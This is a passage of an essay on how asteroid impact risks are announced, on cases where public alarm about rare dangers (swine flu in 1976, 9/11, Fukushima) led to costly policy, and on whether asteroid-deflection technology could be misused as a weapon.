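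Surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, in which a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy and had little idea how often their own county's warnings were wrong, so false alarms they did not notice or remember were unlikely to reduce their trust.

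Evidence from hurricanes is also somewhat reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened the area in the summer of 1996. They found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second hurricane.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests that telling people the probability of an event works better than issuing fewer warnings. Participants used overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly change how closely they followed the advice, though a very high rate led to worse decisions. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow advice. People told that an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting have less reason to feel misled when it misses.

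People may accept too many false alarms about unlikely events. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that measured how much people would pay for imperfect warnings. When the bad event was unlikely, participants did not lower their offers enough to account for the cost of false alarms.

These results apply only partly to asteroids. People are supposed to shelter immediately after a tornado warning, so a false one disrupts what they are doing, and they can learn to ignore the next. An impact scare doesn't require them to do anything. They may learn only that asteroid stories come to nothing, and The Space Review predicted that a jaded public would treat each new announcement with more scepticism. That had not happened by 2025, when the press followed every change in the odds for 2024 YR4 after decades of earlier scares, although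 interest in the story doesn't show that people would be willing to evacuate. In a real threat, unlike any scare so far, the probability of impact would also eventually climb towards 100%.

### When should astronomers announce a possible impact?

Astronomers have tried three rules, and each has failed in its own way:

| Rule | Advantage | Danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Others can check the calculation and observe the asteroid | A mistake becomes world news | 1997 XF11 |
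| Wait for verification | Colleagues can catch mistakes | Better data may overtake the statement, or someone may allege a cover-up | 2000 SG344, 1999 AN10 |
| Wait for a threshold | Few formal warnings | The public can see the odds before officials explain them | 2024 YR4 |

The present system combines the first and third rules. The monitoring centres post their odds as soon as they calculate them, and IAWN issues a formal warning when the odds of impact for an object wider than 10 metres pass 1%. This seems better than any of the rules alone, because outsiders can check the numbers and officials do not have to treat every newly listed object as an emergency.

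Holding back works less well when a risk rating is already public and nobody explains it. In 2006 the asteroid 2004 VD17 was rated level 2 on the Torino Scale, but astronomers said little about it, and a writer in The Space Review complained that this "entirely pointless discretion" had created an air of secrecy. In *A Communications Plan for an International Response to a Threatening NEO*, David and Williamson (2013) summarised a workshop where nearly 40 scientists, journalists and communication specialists addressed this problem. They wanted the warning network to agree in advance on who would speak, and to prepare separate messages for the general hazard, a threat years away and one due within days or months.

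How long to delay a warning while checking the figures should depend on how much time is left before the possible impact. For 2024 YR4, a day of checking would have taken about 1/2,900 of that time. For AL00667, it took half a day to rule out a collision, which could have been a third or more of the time left.

### A proposal to lower the published odds

Germano D'Abramo wanted to change the number rather than the timing. D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, pointed out that the monitoring systems list hundreds of newly found asteroids a year as possible impactors, and that hardly any will hit. He proposed judging each new one by the record of the whole group:

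W = (yearly impacts by asteroids of that size) ÷ (yearly new listings of that size)

D'Abramo's formula for the impact rate gives about one impact in 94,000 years for asteroids between 300 and 390 metres wide. If the systems list ten new asteroids of that size a year, W is roughly one in a million. D'Abramo found a lower W for Apophis, whose published chance of impact reached about 1 in 38 in 2004. He argued that W would have given an early indication that the danger would disappear.

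W shows that appearing on the list means very little, but it is the wrong number for a particular asteroid because it ignores what astronomers have measured about that asteroid's orbit. Impacts are rare because Earth is tiny compared with the space around it. Once observations have narrowed an asteroid's possible positions to a line, and Earth covers a thirty-eighth of that line, the measurements already account for most of that rarity.

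D'Abramo also noted that W was close to 1 for objects the size of the small rock that hit Sudan in 2008. This seemed to confirm the method, but W would be the same for every listed rock of that size, including those with a tiny chance of hitting. If newspapers had printed W for 2024 YR4, they would have replaced a sound forecast with a reassuring one, and they would have had to do the same for an asteroid that was going to hit.

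### More discoveries, more alerts

The Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor will make the choice of threshold more important. They are expected to increase discoveries tenfold, which could bring 20 or 30 asteroids a year to level 1 on the Torino Scale, instead of two or three. Follow-up observations would quickly remove most of them from that level.

Formal warnings should remain much rarer. If forecasts are sound, about one in 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact will hit, so over the long run there can be no more than about 100 such warnings per impact. By D'Abramo's formula, an object at least 10 metres wide hits about once in 13 years, which allows up to eight warnings a year. For objects at least 60 metres wide, the formula allows about one warning every nine years, and Farnocchia's lower impact rate allows one every 50 years. The real numbers should be lower because telescopes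 will still miss many objects, although a new survey working through a backlog could produce a burst of warnings in its first years.

If eight warnings a year proved too many, IAWN could raise the minimum size or the minimum probability. Raising the minimum probability to 10% would cut the maximum number of warnings tenfold. But under that rule IAWN would have issued no formal warning about 2024 YR4, and governments would hear later about an asteroid that was going to hit. Raising the minimum size to 50 metres would remove most of the warnings without delaying any about the asteroids most able to destroy a city. It would also exclude objects like the Chelyabinsk asteroid, so a better rule would keep the 10-metre minimum for impacts due within weeks, when people can still take cover, and use the 50-metre minimum for impacts years away.

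## When has alarm over other rare dangers led governments to do harm?

No impact scare has yet led a government to evacuate a city or shut down an industry. Evidence about how governments respond to public alarm therefore comes mainly from other dangers, including a feared epidemic that did not occur, a terrorist attack and a nuclear accident. Each led to large and costly measures, but the demand for them did not always come from the public.

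### How alarm might turn into policy

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how a small danger can come to dominate politics. Their theory builds on the availability heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid report makes a danger easy to recall, and so makes it seem more likely. Some people repeat the claim, and others who know little about the subject believe it because so many seem to. Doubters often keep quiet to avoid looking callous. People then hear the claim more often and hear fewer objections, so it seems even more plausible. Politicians act because they believe it too, or because voters would punish them for seeming indifferent. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade.

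Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump where a company had buried 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door organising protests, and her group later decided to take a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. The governor, who was fighting a close election, agreed to move 239 families. Studies that reported high rates of illness received wide coverage before other scientists discredited them. An expert panel that endorsed none of the reports of serious harm had little influence. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress created Superfund, a national programme to clean up waste dumps. By 1994 Superfund had received $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argued that campaigns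 for better diet and exercise could have saved far more lives for less money.

Later evidence makes Superfund look more useful than they thought. In 2011 the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found that cleaning up the sites reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by about 20% to 25%. This weakens the leading example of a wasteful cascade, though it does not show that the programme was the best use of the money.

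Kuran and Sunstein accepted that alarming campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but they wanted to give civil servants more protection from public pressure. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticised Sunstein's approach, arguing that people's views of risk also express their cultural values. They wanted procedures that were both rational and accountable to the public.

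The political scientist Moshe Maor paid more attention to the people in charge. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) started from the finding that many people trust their own intuitions too much. An overconfident government may do too much or act too soon. He later argued that some overreactions are deliberate. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2021) proposed that leaders mostly choose them when they are vulnerable to voters.

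Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, counted a policy as an overreaction if it imposes real or perceived costs without offsetting real or perceived benefits. Because this definition includes perceptions, the same measure can be an overreaction to its critics and a sound precaution to its supporters. Weighing the costs and benefits that officials could have expected leaves less room for opinion.

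The two theories also differ on whether public alarm must come before government action. A cascade requires it, but overconfident officials can overreact while the public is calm.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. Thirteen fell ill and one of them died. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 had been infected. Nobody found the virus spreading among people anywhere else.

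*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's response from interviews and official files. On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these numbers. The agency's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, heard Sencer's case and told the budget director of projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans". Over those five days, with no new data, officials had come to describe a small chance of an epidemic of unknown severity as a certain catastrophe.

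President Ford announced on 24 March 1976 that the government would offer a swine flu vaccine to every American. Sencer and Millar (2006), who had helped to run the programme, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They reported that it cost $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, starting in October. No pandemic came, and in November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated patients. The government stopped the vaccinations on 16 December.

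Several hundred people developed the syndrome and more than 30 died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*. The vaccine did not cause all these cases. Officials then believed that about 5,000 Americans developed the syndrome every year, so about 200 cases would be expected among 45 million people in ten weeks even without the vaccine. In 1979 Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. Leonard Kurland and colleagues suggested in 1985 that doctors might have found more cases in vaccinated patients because they looked harder for them. But when researchers re-examined cases from Michigan and Minnesota in 1991, they again found a higher risk in the first six weeks after vaccination, so much of the excess was probably real.

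Public alarm did little to start the programme. After some striking reports in February, the news media dropped the story for a month while officials and experts made their plans. A poll in August found that 93% of Americans had heard of the programme but only 53% intended to be vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg blamed overconfident specialists, some of whom also hoped to demonstrate the value of preventive medicine. One leading expert believed, based on only three pandemics, that they came every 11 years. The episode fits Maor's account better than it fits an availability cascade, and giving officials more protection from public pressure would not have helped.

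But the experts did keep quiet about their doubts, much as Kuran and Sunstein would predict. Ford asked scientists at a White House meeting whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke. One later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was clearly real.

Officials also worried about how the public would react later. Mathews thought that no politician could explain to voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act. A participant in the White House discussions called Sencer's memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford rejected the advice.

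Alarm about a different disease then removed a major obstacle. The vaccine's manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, and Congress had not yet passed a law to provide it. In early August, news broke that older men who had attended a convention in Philadelphia had died of an unexplained illness, later named Legionnaires' disease. Laboratory tests ruled out flu within days, but Congress still passed the law in about a week. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that without the alarm, the bill might still have been pending two years later.

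In October three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. The resulting public alarm led nine states to suspend vaccinations. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some deaths soon after vaccination were inevitable. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and most of the suspensions were brief.

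### Judging the swine flu decision by what was known

Judged by its results, the programme failed. It cost $137 million, probably caused some deaths, and protected people from a disease that was not spreading. The decision looks more defensible when judged by what officials knew in March 1976.

Suppose that a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and that vaccination could have prevented half of those deaths. With a 2% chance of a pandemic, the programme would have saved 500 lives on average, at $274,000 each in 1976 prices. With a 20% chance, it would have saved 5,000. Even saving 500 lives would have justified the cost by the standards governments often use. Officials also had to hurry because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise them, which would have delayed production for months.

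That makes a good case for producing the vaccine, but the government could have produced it without injecting it. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, asked what evidence would make them stop and store it instead. Nobody answered, and officials did not invite him to the White House. Sencer's staff had rejected storage because the vaccine takes two weeks to work and airline passengers could spread the virus faster than that. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested that the government could have prepared everything and begun injections only after a second outbreak of a given size. Some sceptics told them that states could have planned and vaccinated within two months. This seems optimistic, since the programme reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks.

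Waiting could also have led to deaths. If a delay meant 5,000 extra deaths in a pandemic, and a side effect of the vaccine killed 30 people, immediate vaccination would save lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.6%. By October, after seven months without another outbreak, the chance had presumably fallen, but nobody could tell whether it was below 0.6%. Sencer and Millar cite a survey of experts from early that autumn, which found that vaccination would offer the best value if limited to people over 25.

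Officials did not know how common the side effect would be. Sencer and Millar write that military vaccines had included a similar virus for years with no documented harm. But when a Minnesota health official searched the medical literature in November, he found earlier reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination. Officials could not have learned the size of the risk from those reports, but the reports were a reason for caution in vaccinating healthy people.

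On the evidence available, producing the vaccine was a sensible gamble, but the arguments for and against injecting people with it were closely balanced. The clearest mistake was committing to both in March, because officials could have waited until the summer to decide about injections and lost little.

### American travel after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed about 3,000 people. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles on US airlines that October than a year earlier. Some people who would have flown apparently drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile.

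In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) compared fatal road crashes in the 12 months after the September 11 attacks with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He raised that average by nine a month because crashes had already been slightly higher in early 2001. He found 1,505 extra fatal crashes and an estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of people who died on the planes. Driving had increased most on rural interstate highways, where Americans make many of their long journeys. Fatal crashes returned to normal after a year, at about the same time as traffic.

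The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, after allowing for weather, road conditions and existing trends. That is about 980 over three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for October to December. They put the eventual total as high as 2,300.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier study by Gigerenzer, argued that his method could not test his explanation and that he might have committed an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. National totals show that flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but they do not show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Gigerenzer acknowledged that he could not rule out other causes.

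A rough calculation suggests there were some. Driving was growing by 0.9% a year before the attacks and by about 2.9% in the year after them. About 42,000 Americans died on the roads each year, so an extra 2% of driving at average risk would have killed around 840 people. Some of the remaining deaths may have had other causes, such as anxious people driving less carefully.

No government told Americans to drive, so most of these deaths are evidence that fear can kill people directly, without leading to a harmful policy. Fear does not always kill people this way. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months, but they also drove less, and highway deaths fell.

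After the September 11 attacks, Congress required airports to screen checked baggage for explosives and put federal employees in charge of screening passengers. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, used differences in when airports introduced these measures to estimate their effects. They found that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6% overall and 9% at the 50 busiest airports, while the change to federal screeners had little effect. In 2010, the statistician Nate Silver reported in the New York Times their estimate that the drop in passengers led to roughly 130 extra road deaths every three months.

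That estimate depends on how many of the missing passengers drove instead, which nobody counted. The number of bombings the screening prevented is also unknown, so its net effect on safety is unclear. Baggage screening can explain only a small part of Gigerenzer's total, because the 12 months he studied ended in September 2002 and airports had until the end of that year to screen every bag.

Kuran and Sunstein warned about this kind of harm before the attacks. In 1996 a TWA airliner crashed near New York, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours spread that terrorists were responsible. A White House commission proposed new security measures after only 45 days, and the government soon adopted most of them, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein argued that there was no evidence of a bomb and that slower, more expensive flights would lead more people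 to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

Their point about roads was a good one, but two years later terrorists attacked American airliners, and concern about terrorism no longer looked so exaggerated. Even so, the measures adopted after 1996 were not necessarily worth their cost. A computer system that followed from the commission's work selected more than half of the hijackers for extra checks, but the rules applied those checks only to their luggage.

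### The Fukushima evacuation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan. The tsunami also cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. Within about a day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, and later evacuated some areas further away. More than 150,000 people eventually left their homes, some without an order.

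The evacuation was especially dangerous for the old and sick. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during it or soon afterwards, some after long journeys without medical care. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, such as exhaustion, stress and interrupted treatment. That total includes some people displaced by the earthquake or tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of these deaths.

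Radiation seems to have done much less damage. In 2021 the United Nations committee that studies its effects reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and did not expect a detectable rise in cancer. This might be partly because people had left. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated in 2012 that the accident would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100, and that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 more. They assumed that even tiny doses carry some risk, which other specialists dispute. Even if they were right, the evacuation probably killed more people than it saved.

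Officials ordered the first evacuations within hours, before public pressure could have had much effect. They did not know how much radiation would escape, and later that month a government adviser prepared a worst case in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away. It was therefore reasonable to move healthy residents quickly, but much less reasonable to move frail patients without doctors or suitable vehicles, since the danger of the journey to them was obvious at the time. Keeping people away for so long is also hard to defend. In 2017 Ian Waddington, Philip Thomas and colleagues compared the radiation people avoided with the cost of relocating them, and found little justification for moving anyone away permanently.

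### The reactor shutdowns

Public opinion had more influence over what happened to Japan's other reactors. They closed one after another for routine inspections, and local leaders, facing strong public opposition, were reluctant to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Nuclear plants had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity, and power companies replaced it largely by burning imported fossil fuels.

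In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how higher electricity prices affected deaths. Prices rose by different amounts in different regions, by as much as 38%. They first estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and then how much the lower use increased deaths in very cold weather, when people need heating. They concluded that the price rises caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the country's population. If the price rises caused deaths at the same rate in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600.

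The estimate has weaknesses. World fuel prices were also high in these years, so the shutdowns did not cause the whole increase in electricity prices. The government was also asking people to save electricity, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. That request probably did harm too, since Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that energy-saving campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. The figure of 1,280 also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

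However, a shutdown also reduces the chance of another accident. The meltdowns had exposed serious failures of regulation, and a new regulator did not bring in stricter safety rules until 2013. Japan had good reason to close its most exposed reactors while engineers checked them, but less reason to keep almost all of them closed for years. Public fear of radiation was an important reason they stayed closed. Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution creates hazards of its own, and in this case the hazard was cold homes, which frightened people much less than reactors did.

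Germany reacted strongly too, although the accident had revealed little about its reactors and the country has no comparable tsunami risk. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of German nuclear plants only months earlier. Within days of the meltdowns, and less than two weeks before an important state election, it ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and it soon set a date for closing the rest. This is close to what Maor describes, a drastic decision by leaders vulnerable to voters, although alarm revived and hastened a policy that an earlier government had already adopted. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the German closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants produced more air pollution.

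### When alarm helped and calm did harm

Alarm can also lead to good policy before the evidence is complete. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many worried Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned the gases from most spray cans. Manufacturers complained that the danger was unproven. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

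Too little alarm can also be deadly. In 2008 engineers working for the owner of Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant's defences allowed for less than six. The company asked for more research and had not built stronger defences by 2011, and the regulator did not force it to. A little more public alarm about tsunamis might have prevented the 2011 accident and its aftermath. In *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, Maor and Tosun cite a theory that governments swing between doing too little and doing too much because they respond unevenly to information. Japan's nuclear policy before and after 2011 fits that description.

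Health officials had a similar experience with epidemics. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) covers both the 1976 decision and the early years of HIV/AIDS, when authorities acted too slowly. At a meeting in January 1983, CDC scientists urged blood banks to do more to exclude donors who might carry the disease, but many banks thought the evidence was too weak and feared losing donors. Roughly half of the 16,000 Americans with haemophilia, who depended on products made from donated blood, eventually caught HIV. Many were infected before the meeting, but faster action would have protected some of the others.

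### Why a list of failures is not enough

Kuran and Sunstein admitted in a footnote that they chose their cases because they illustrated the theory well. Such cases show that alarm can lead to harmful policy, but not how often it does. Ten examples of harm would mean a rate of 50% if the public had been seriously alarmed 20 times, but 1% if it had been alarmed 1,000 times.

Cases where alarm led to harm are also easier to find than cases where it didn't. The swine flu programme led to official inquiries, lawsuits and a book, and people still remember it as a fiasco. When alarm leads only to a useful inspection, or fades before anyone acts, few people write about it. Swine flu, airport security and Fukushima are famous partly because something went wrong, so they too are a biased sample.

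Even a reliable failure rate would not show that alarm caused the harm, because governments also adopt harmful policies when nobody is frightened. If 10% of the measures taken during public alarm did more harm than good, and so did 10% of those taken without alarm, alarm would have made no difference. The comparison would also have to include the harm that governments allow by doing nothing.

A fairer study would choose its cases before looking at the results. Researchers could list every danger that led the television news for several days in a given decade, find equally serious dangers that received little attention, and record what the government did about each. Other experts, without being told how events turned out, could then judge the decisions using only the information available at the time. Nobody seems to have done such a study.

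## Could defences against asteroids be more dangerous than asteroids?

A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it, so a government that built such a defence to reassure a frightened public could leave everyone less safe. Researchers call this the deflection dilemma. The danger depends a great deal on the kind of defence. A small spacecraft that rams an asteroid has much less potential for misuse than a stock of nuclear explosives, which also carries risks unrelated to steering asteroids.

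### Sagan and Ostro's argument

The idea of using an asteroid as a weapon predates the worry that someone might do so. *Planet wars*, a 2022 Open Forum article by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, describes a 1964 book in which Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb" as the ultimate deterrent. They considered its slowness an advantage, because they thought no enemy would fear a surprise attack with a captured asteroid that would take at least several hours to bring down.

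Thirty years later Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer and populariser of science, and Steven Ostro of JPL saw the same possibility as a reason for restraint. They wrote about it in Nature, in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), and at greater length in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They began the longer paper by noting how rarely anyone would need a defence. They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would release 100,000 megatons and probably kill more than a billion people. But they put such impacts roughly 500,000 years apart, so the odds were about 5,000 to 1 against one in the 21st century.

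They then argued that equipment for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them into it. Steering one into Earth is harder, but they did not think it was harder by orders of magnitude.

Chances to misuse the equipment would also come much more often than the need for it. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide that crossed Earth's orbit, and Sagan and Ostro expected that about once a century one of these would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. Once astronomers had found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, such an opportunity might come about every five years, compared with one natural catastrophe every 500,000 years, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. However, this is a ratio of opportunities, and someone would still have to want to use one and be able to.

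Sagan and Ostro thought somebody might misuse the technology for deflecting asteroids. They pointed out that Hitler had ordered the destruction of his own country in 1945, and they also worried about religious fanatics and careless technicians. They saw no safeguard they could trust. Two ideas were to give the technology to many countries, so that each could counter misuse by another, and to reserve it for the United Nations, but they called both "wildly unrealistic at present".

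Finally, they argued that waiting would have almost no downside. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would take 30 years and $300 million to find more than 95% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Astronomers would then probably learn of any impact decades or centuries ahead, which would leave time to build a defence with cheaper and safer technology. They advised surveying first and building a defence only after finding an asteroid that was going to hit. Deudney later wrote that they had urged delay even in surveying, but in this article they called Spaceguard a reasonable precaution.

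The advice works less well for comets from far beyond the planets, which may be detected only a few months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. They accepted this risk because a defence against comets was probably beyond the world's means and would create dangers that seemed even less acceptable.

Sagan and Ostro also feared that the survey might alarm the public. It could list more than 30,000 objects at least 100 metres wide, and thousands of them would pass closer than the Moon before astronomers found one about to hit. People might be more anxious than when they knew nothing, and might demand defences against "even nonexistent threats". To prevent this, Sagan and Ostro called for accurate orbits, realistic risk assessments and better public education.

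### A break-even calculation

A simple comparison shows when a defence adds risk. Let *m* be the yearly chance that someone misuses it to cause a catastrophe, *n* the yearly chance of an equally bad natural impact, and *s* the share of those impacts that the defence would prevent. The defence adds risk if

m > n × s

With Sagan and Ostro's interval, the yearly chance of an impact, *n*, is 1 in 500,000. If the defence would stop 90% of impacts, it adds more risk than it removes when the chance of misuse, *m*, is above about 1 in 560,000 a year, or 1 in 5,600 over a century.

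Finding asteroids lowers the break-even chance of misuse. Surveys have already ruled out impacts by about nine-tenths of the large asteroids for the next hundred years. For that period, *n* and the break-even chance both fall tenfold, to about 1 in 5 million and about 1 in 5.6 million a year respectively.

Even this overstates the benefit of building a defence in advance, because it counts impacts that a defence built later could also prevent. If astronomers discover an asteroid 40 years before it hits, governments can start building then. A ready-made defence helps only if the warning is too short to build one but long enough to use one. If that were true of one in five of the remaining impacts, the break-even chance of misuse would be 1 in 25 million a year.

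The answer is different for smaller asteroids. In *Planetary Defence* (2023), Michael Byers, a specialist in international law, and the astronomer Aaron Boley estimate that asteroids wider than 140 metres hit Earth about once every 30,000 years on average, and that astronomers have found only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre wide. On these figures, an undiscovered one hits about once every 43,000 years.

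| Defence | Yearly natural risk (*n*) | Share prevented (*s*) | Break-even yearly chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against large asteroids, before any survey | 1 in 500,000 | 90% | 1 in 560,000 |
| The same, with 90% found and ruled out | 1 in 5 million | 90% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| The same, counting only impacts that a later defence would miss | 1 in 5 million | 20% | 1 in 25 million |
| Against asteroids wider than 140 metres, with 30% found and ruled out | 1 in 43,000 | 50% | 1 in 86,000 |

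The shares prevented are guesses. The last row covers regional disasters, so a defence that could also move much larger asteroids would not belong in that row. The table still shows that the case for a ready-made defence is much stronger against mid-sized asteroids than against the giant ones in films.

Nobody can show whether the chance of misuse is above or below 1 in 25 million a year. But by this calculation, a standing defence against very large asteroids could now achieve little. Sagan and Ostro's figures gave an average of 3,000 deaths a year from such impacts. Now that 90% of these asteroids have been found and ruled out as threats for the coming century, the average for that period is about 300 a year.

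Surveys also add to the risk of misuse, because they give a would-be attacker more known asteroids to choose from. They are still worth continuing, since early discovery makes it safe to wait. The added risk is a stronger argument against keeping powerful interceptors ready after most potentially dangerous asteroids have been found to be harmless.

### How much does waiting cost?

Astronomers would probably have decades of warning before an asteroid a kilometre wide hit, but they are less likely to have that long for a smaller one. In a 2021 exercise that Byers and Boley describe, astronomers discovered an imaginary asteroid only six months before impact. Within a week they knew it would hit, but planners found that no spacecraft could leave in time to stop it. The asteroid turned out to be about 100 metres across and heading for the area where Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic meet.

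Byers and Boley drew two lessons that do not involve keeping interceptors ready. A sensitive survey a decade earlier could have found the asteroid in time for a deflection mission, and space agencies lack reconnaissance spacecraft that they can launch at short notice to measure an asteroid's size and path. Telescopes and cameras make waiting safer, and they give an attacker little beyond information because they cannot deflect an asteroid.

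Byers and Boley also suggest placing spacecraft near the Moon in advance, equipped to study and deflect an asteroid. This would save time when the odds of impact were still uncertain. It would also be a small step towards the "launch-ready armada" that Sagan and Ostro did not find reassuring, so what the spacecraft carried and who controlled them would matter a great deal.

### Why an asteroid would make a poor weapon

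Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, has published the fullest reply to Sagan and Ostro. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that hardly anyone would choose such a weapon.

An asteroid would be a slow weapon. The RAND Corporation concluded, in a study of space weapons quoted by Founders Pledge, that an asteroid would take months at best to produce a result after the decision to use it. By then the war might be over, or the attacker might have changed its mind. Astronomers in other countries would also be able to see an asteroid large enough to do serious damage, and would have time to warn the target.

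An asteroid would also be hard to aim. A defender only has to make it miss Earth, while an attacker has to hit Earth, and usually one particular part of it. Founders Pledge concludes that a country able to deflect an asteroid would not necessarily be able to aim one. Sagan and Ostro had accepted that aiming was harder, so the disagreement is about how much harder, and neither side gives a figure.

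Finally, anyone capable of using an asteroid as a weapon would have better weapons. According to the RAND study, asteroids "might be of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear arsenals. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons cheaper. An attacker could use each asteroid only once, and would have to wait for a suitable one to come by.

Founders Pledge admits that armed forces do not always choose weapons sensibly. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use. Some groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have seemed to want destruction on a huge scale. But a cult would struggle to hide a space programme for years, and a deranged ruler with nuclear missiles could use them immediately instead of spending years diverting an asteroid.

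The asteroid's size is another difficulty for an attacker. One large enough to do more damage than existing weapons would probably ruin the attacker's own climate and harvests. A smaller one might destroy a city, but a nuclear power can already do that quickly and accurately.

Founders Pledge argues that the target could push an incoming asteroid off course again, but this works only if the target or one of its allies has a defence. If a single country had the technology, others would lack that protection. The argument therefore supports sharing the technology, which Sagan and Ostro considered unrealistic.

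Overall, though, the reply is convincing for the near future. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had cited Sagan on its website in warning that deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century. The reply persuaded the charity to revise the page to reflect Founders Pledge's arguments.

Small kinetic impactors such as NASA's DART give the least reason to worry. Byers and Boley estimate that a 500-kilogram spacecraft hitting DART's target, the asteroid Dimorphos, at 6.6 kilometres a second would change its speed by about a millimetre a second. By their formula, a change of that size takes about 35 years to shift an asteroid's position at Earth by one Earth radius. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have about 200 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same impact would take thousands of years to shift it that far.

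This is useful against a mid-sized asteroid that astronomers have discovered early, but almost useless to someone who wants to cause a global catastrophe. Dimorphos also orbits a larger asteroid, and the test had no risk of sending it towards Earth. Deudney wrote before the test that success would demonstrate a destructive capability "vastly exceeding that of nuclear weapons", but this claim confused the energy of a large asteroid with the ability to steer one.

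### Deudney and Ord

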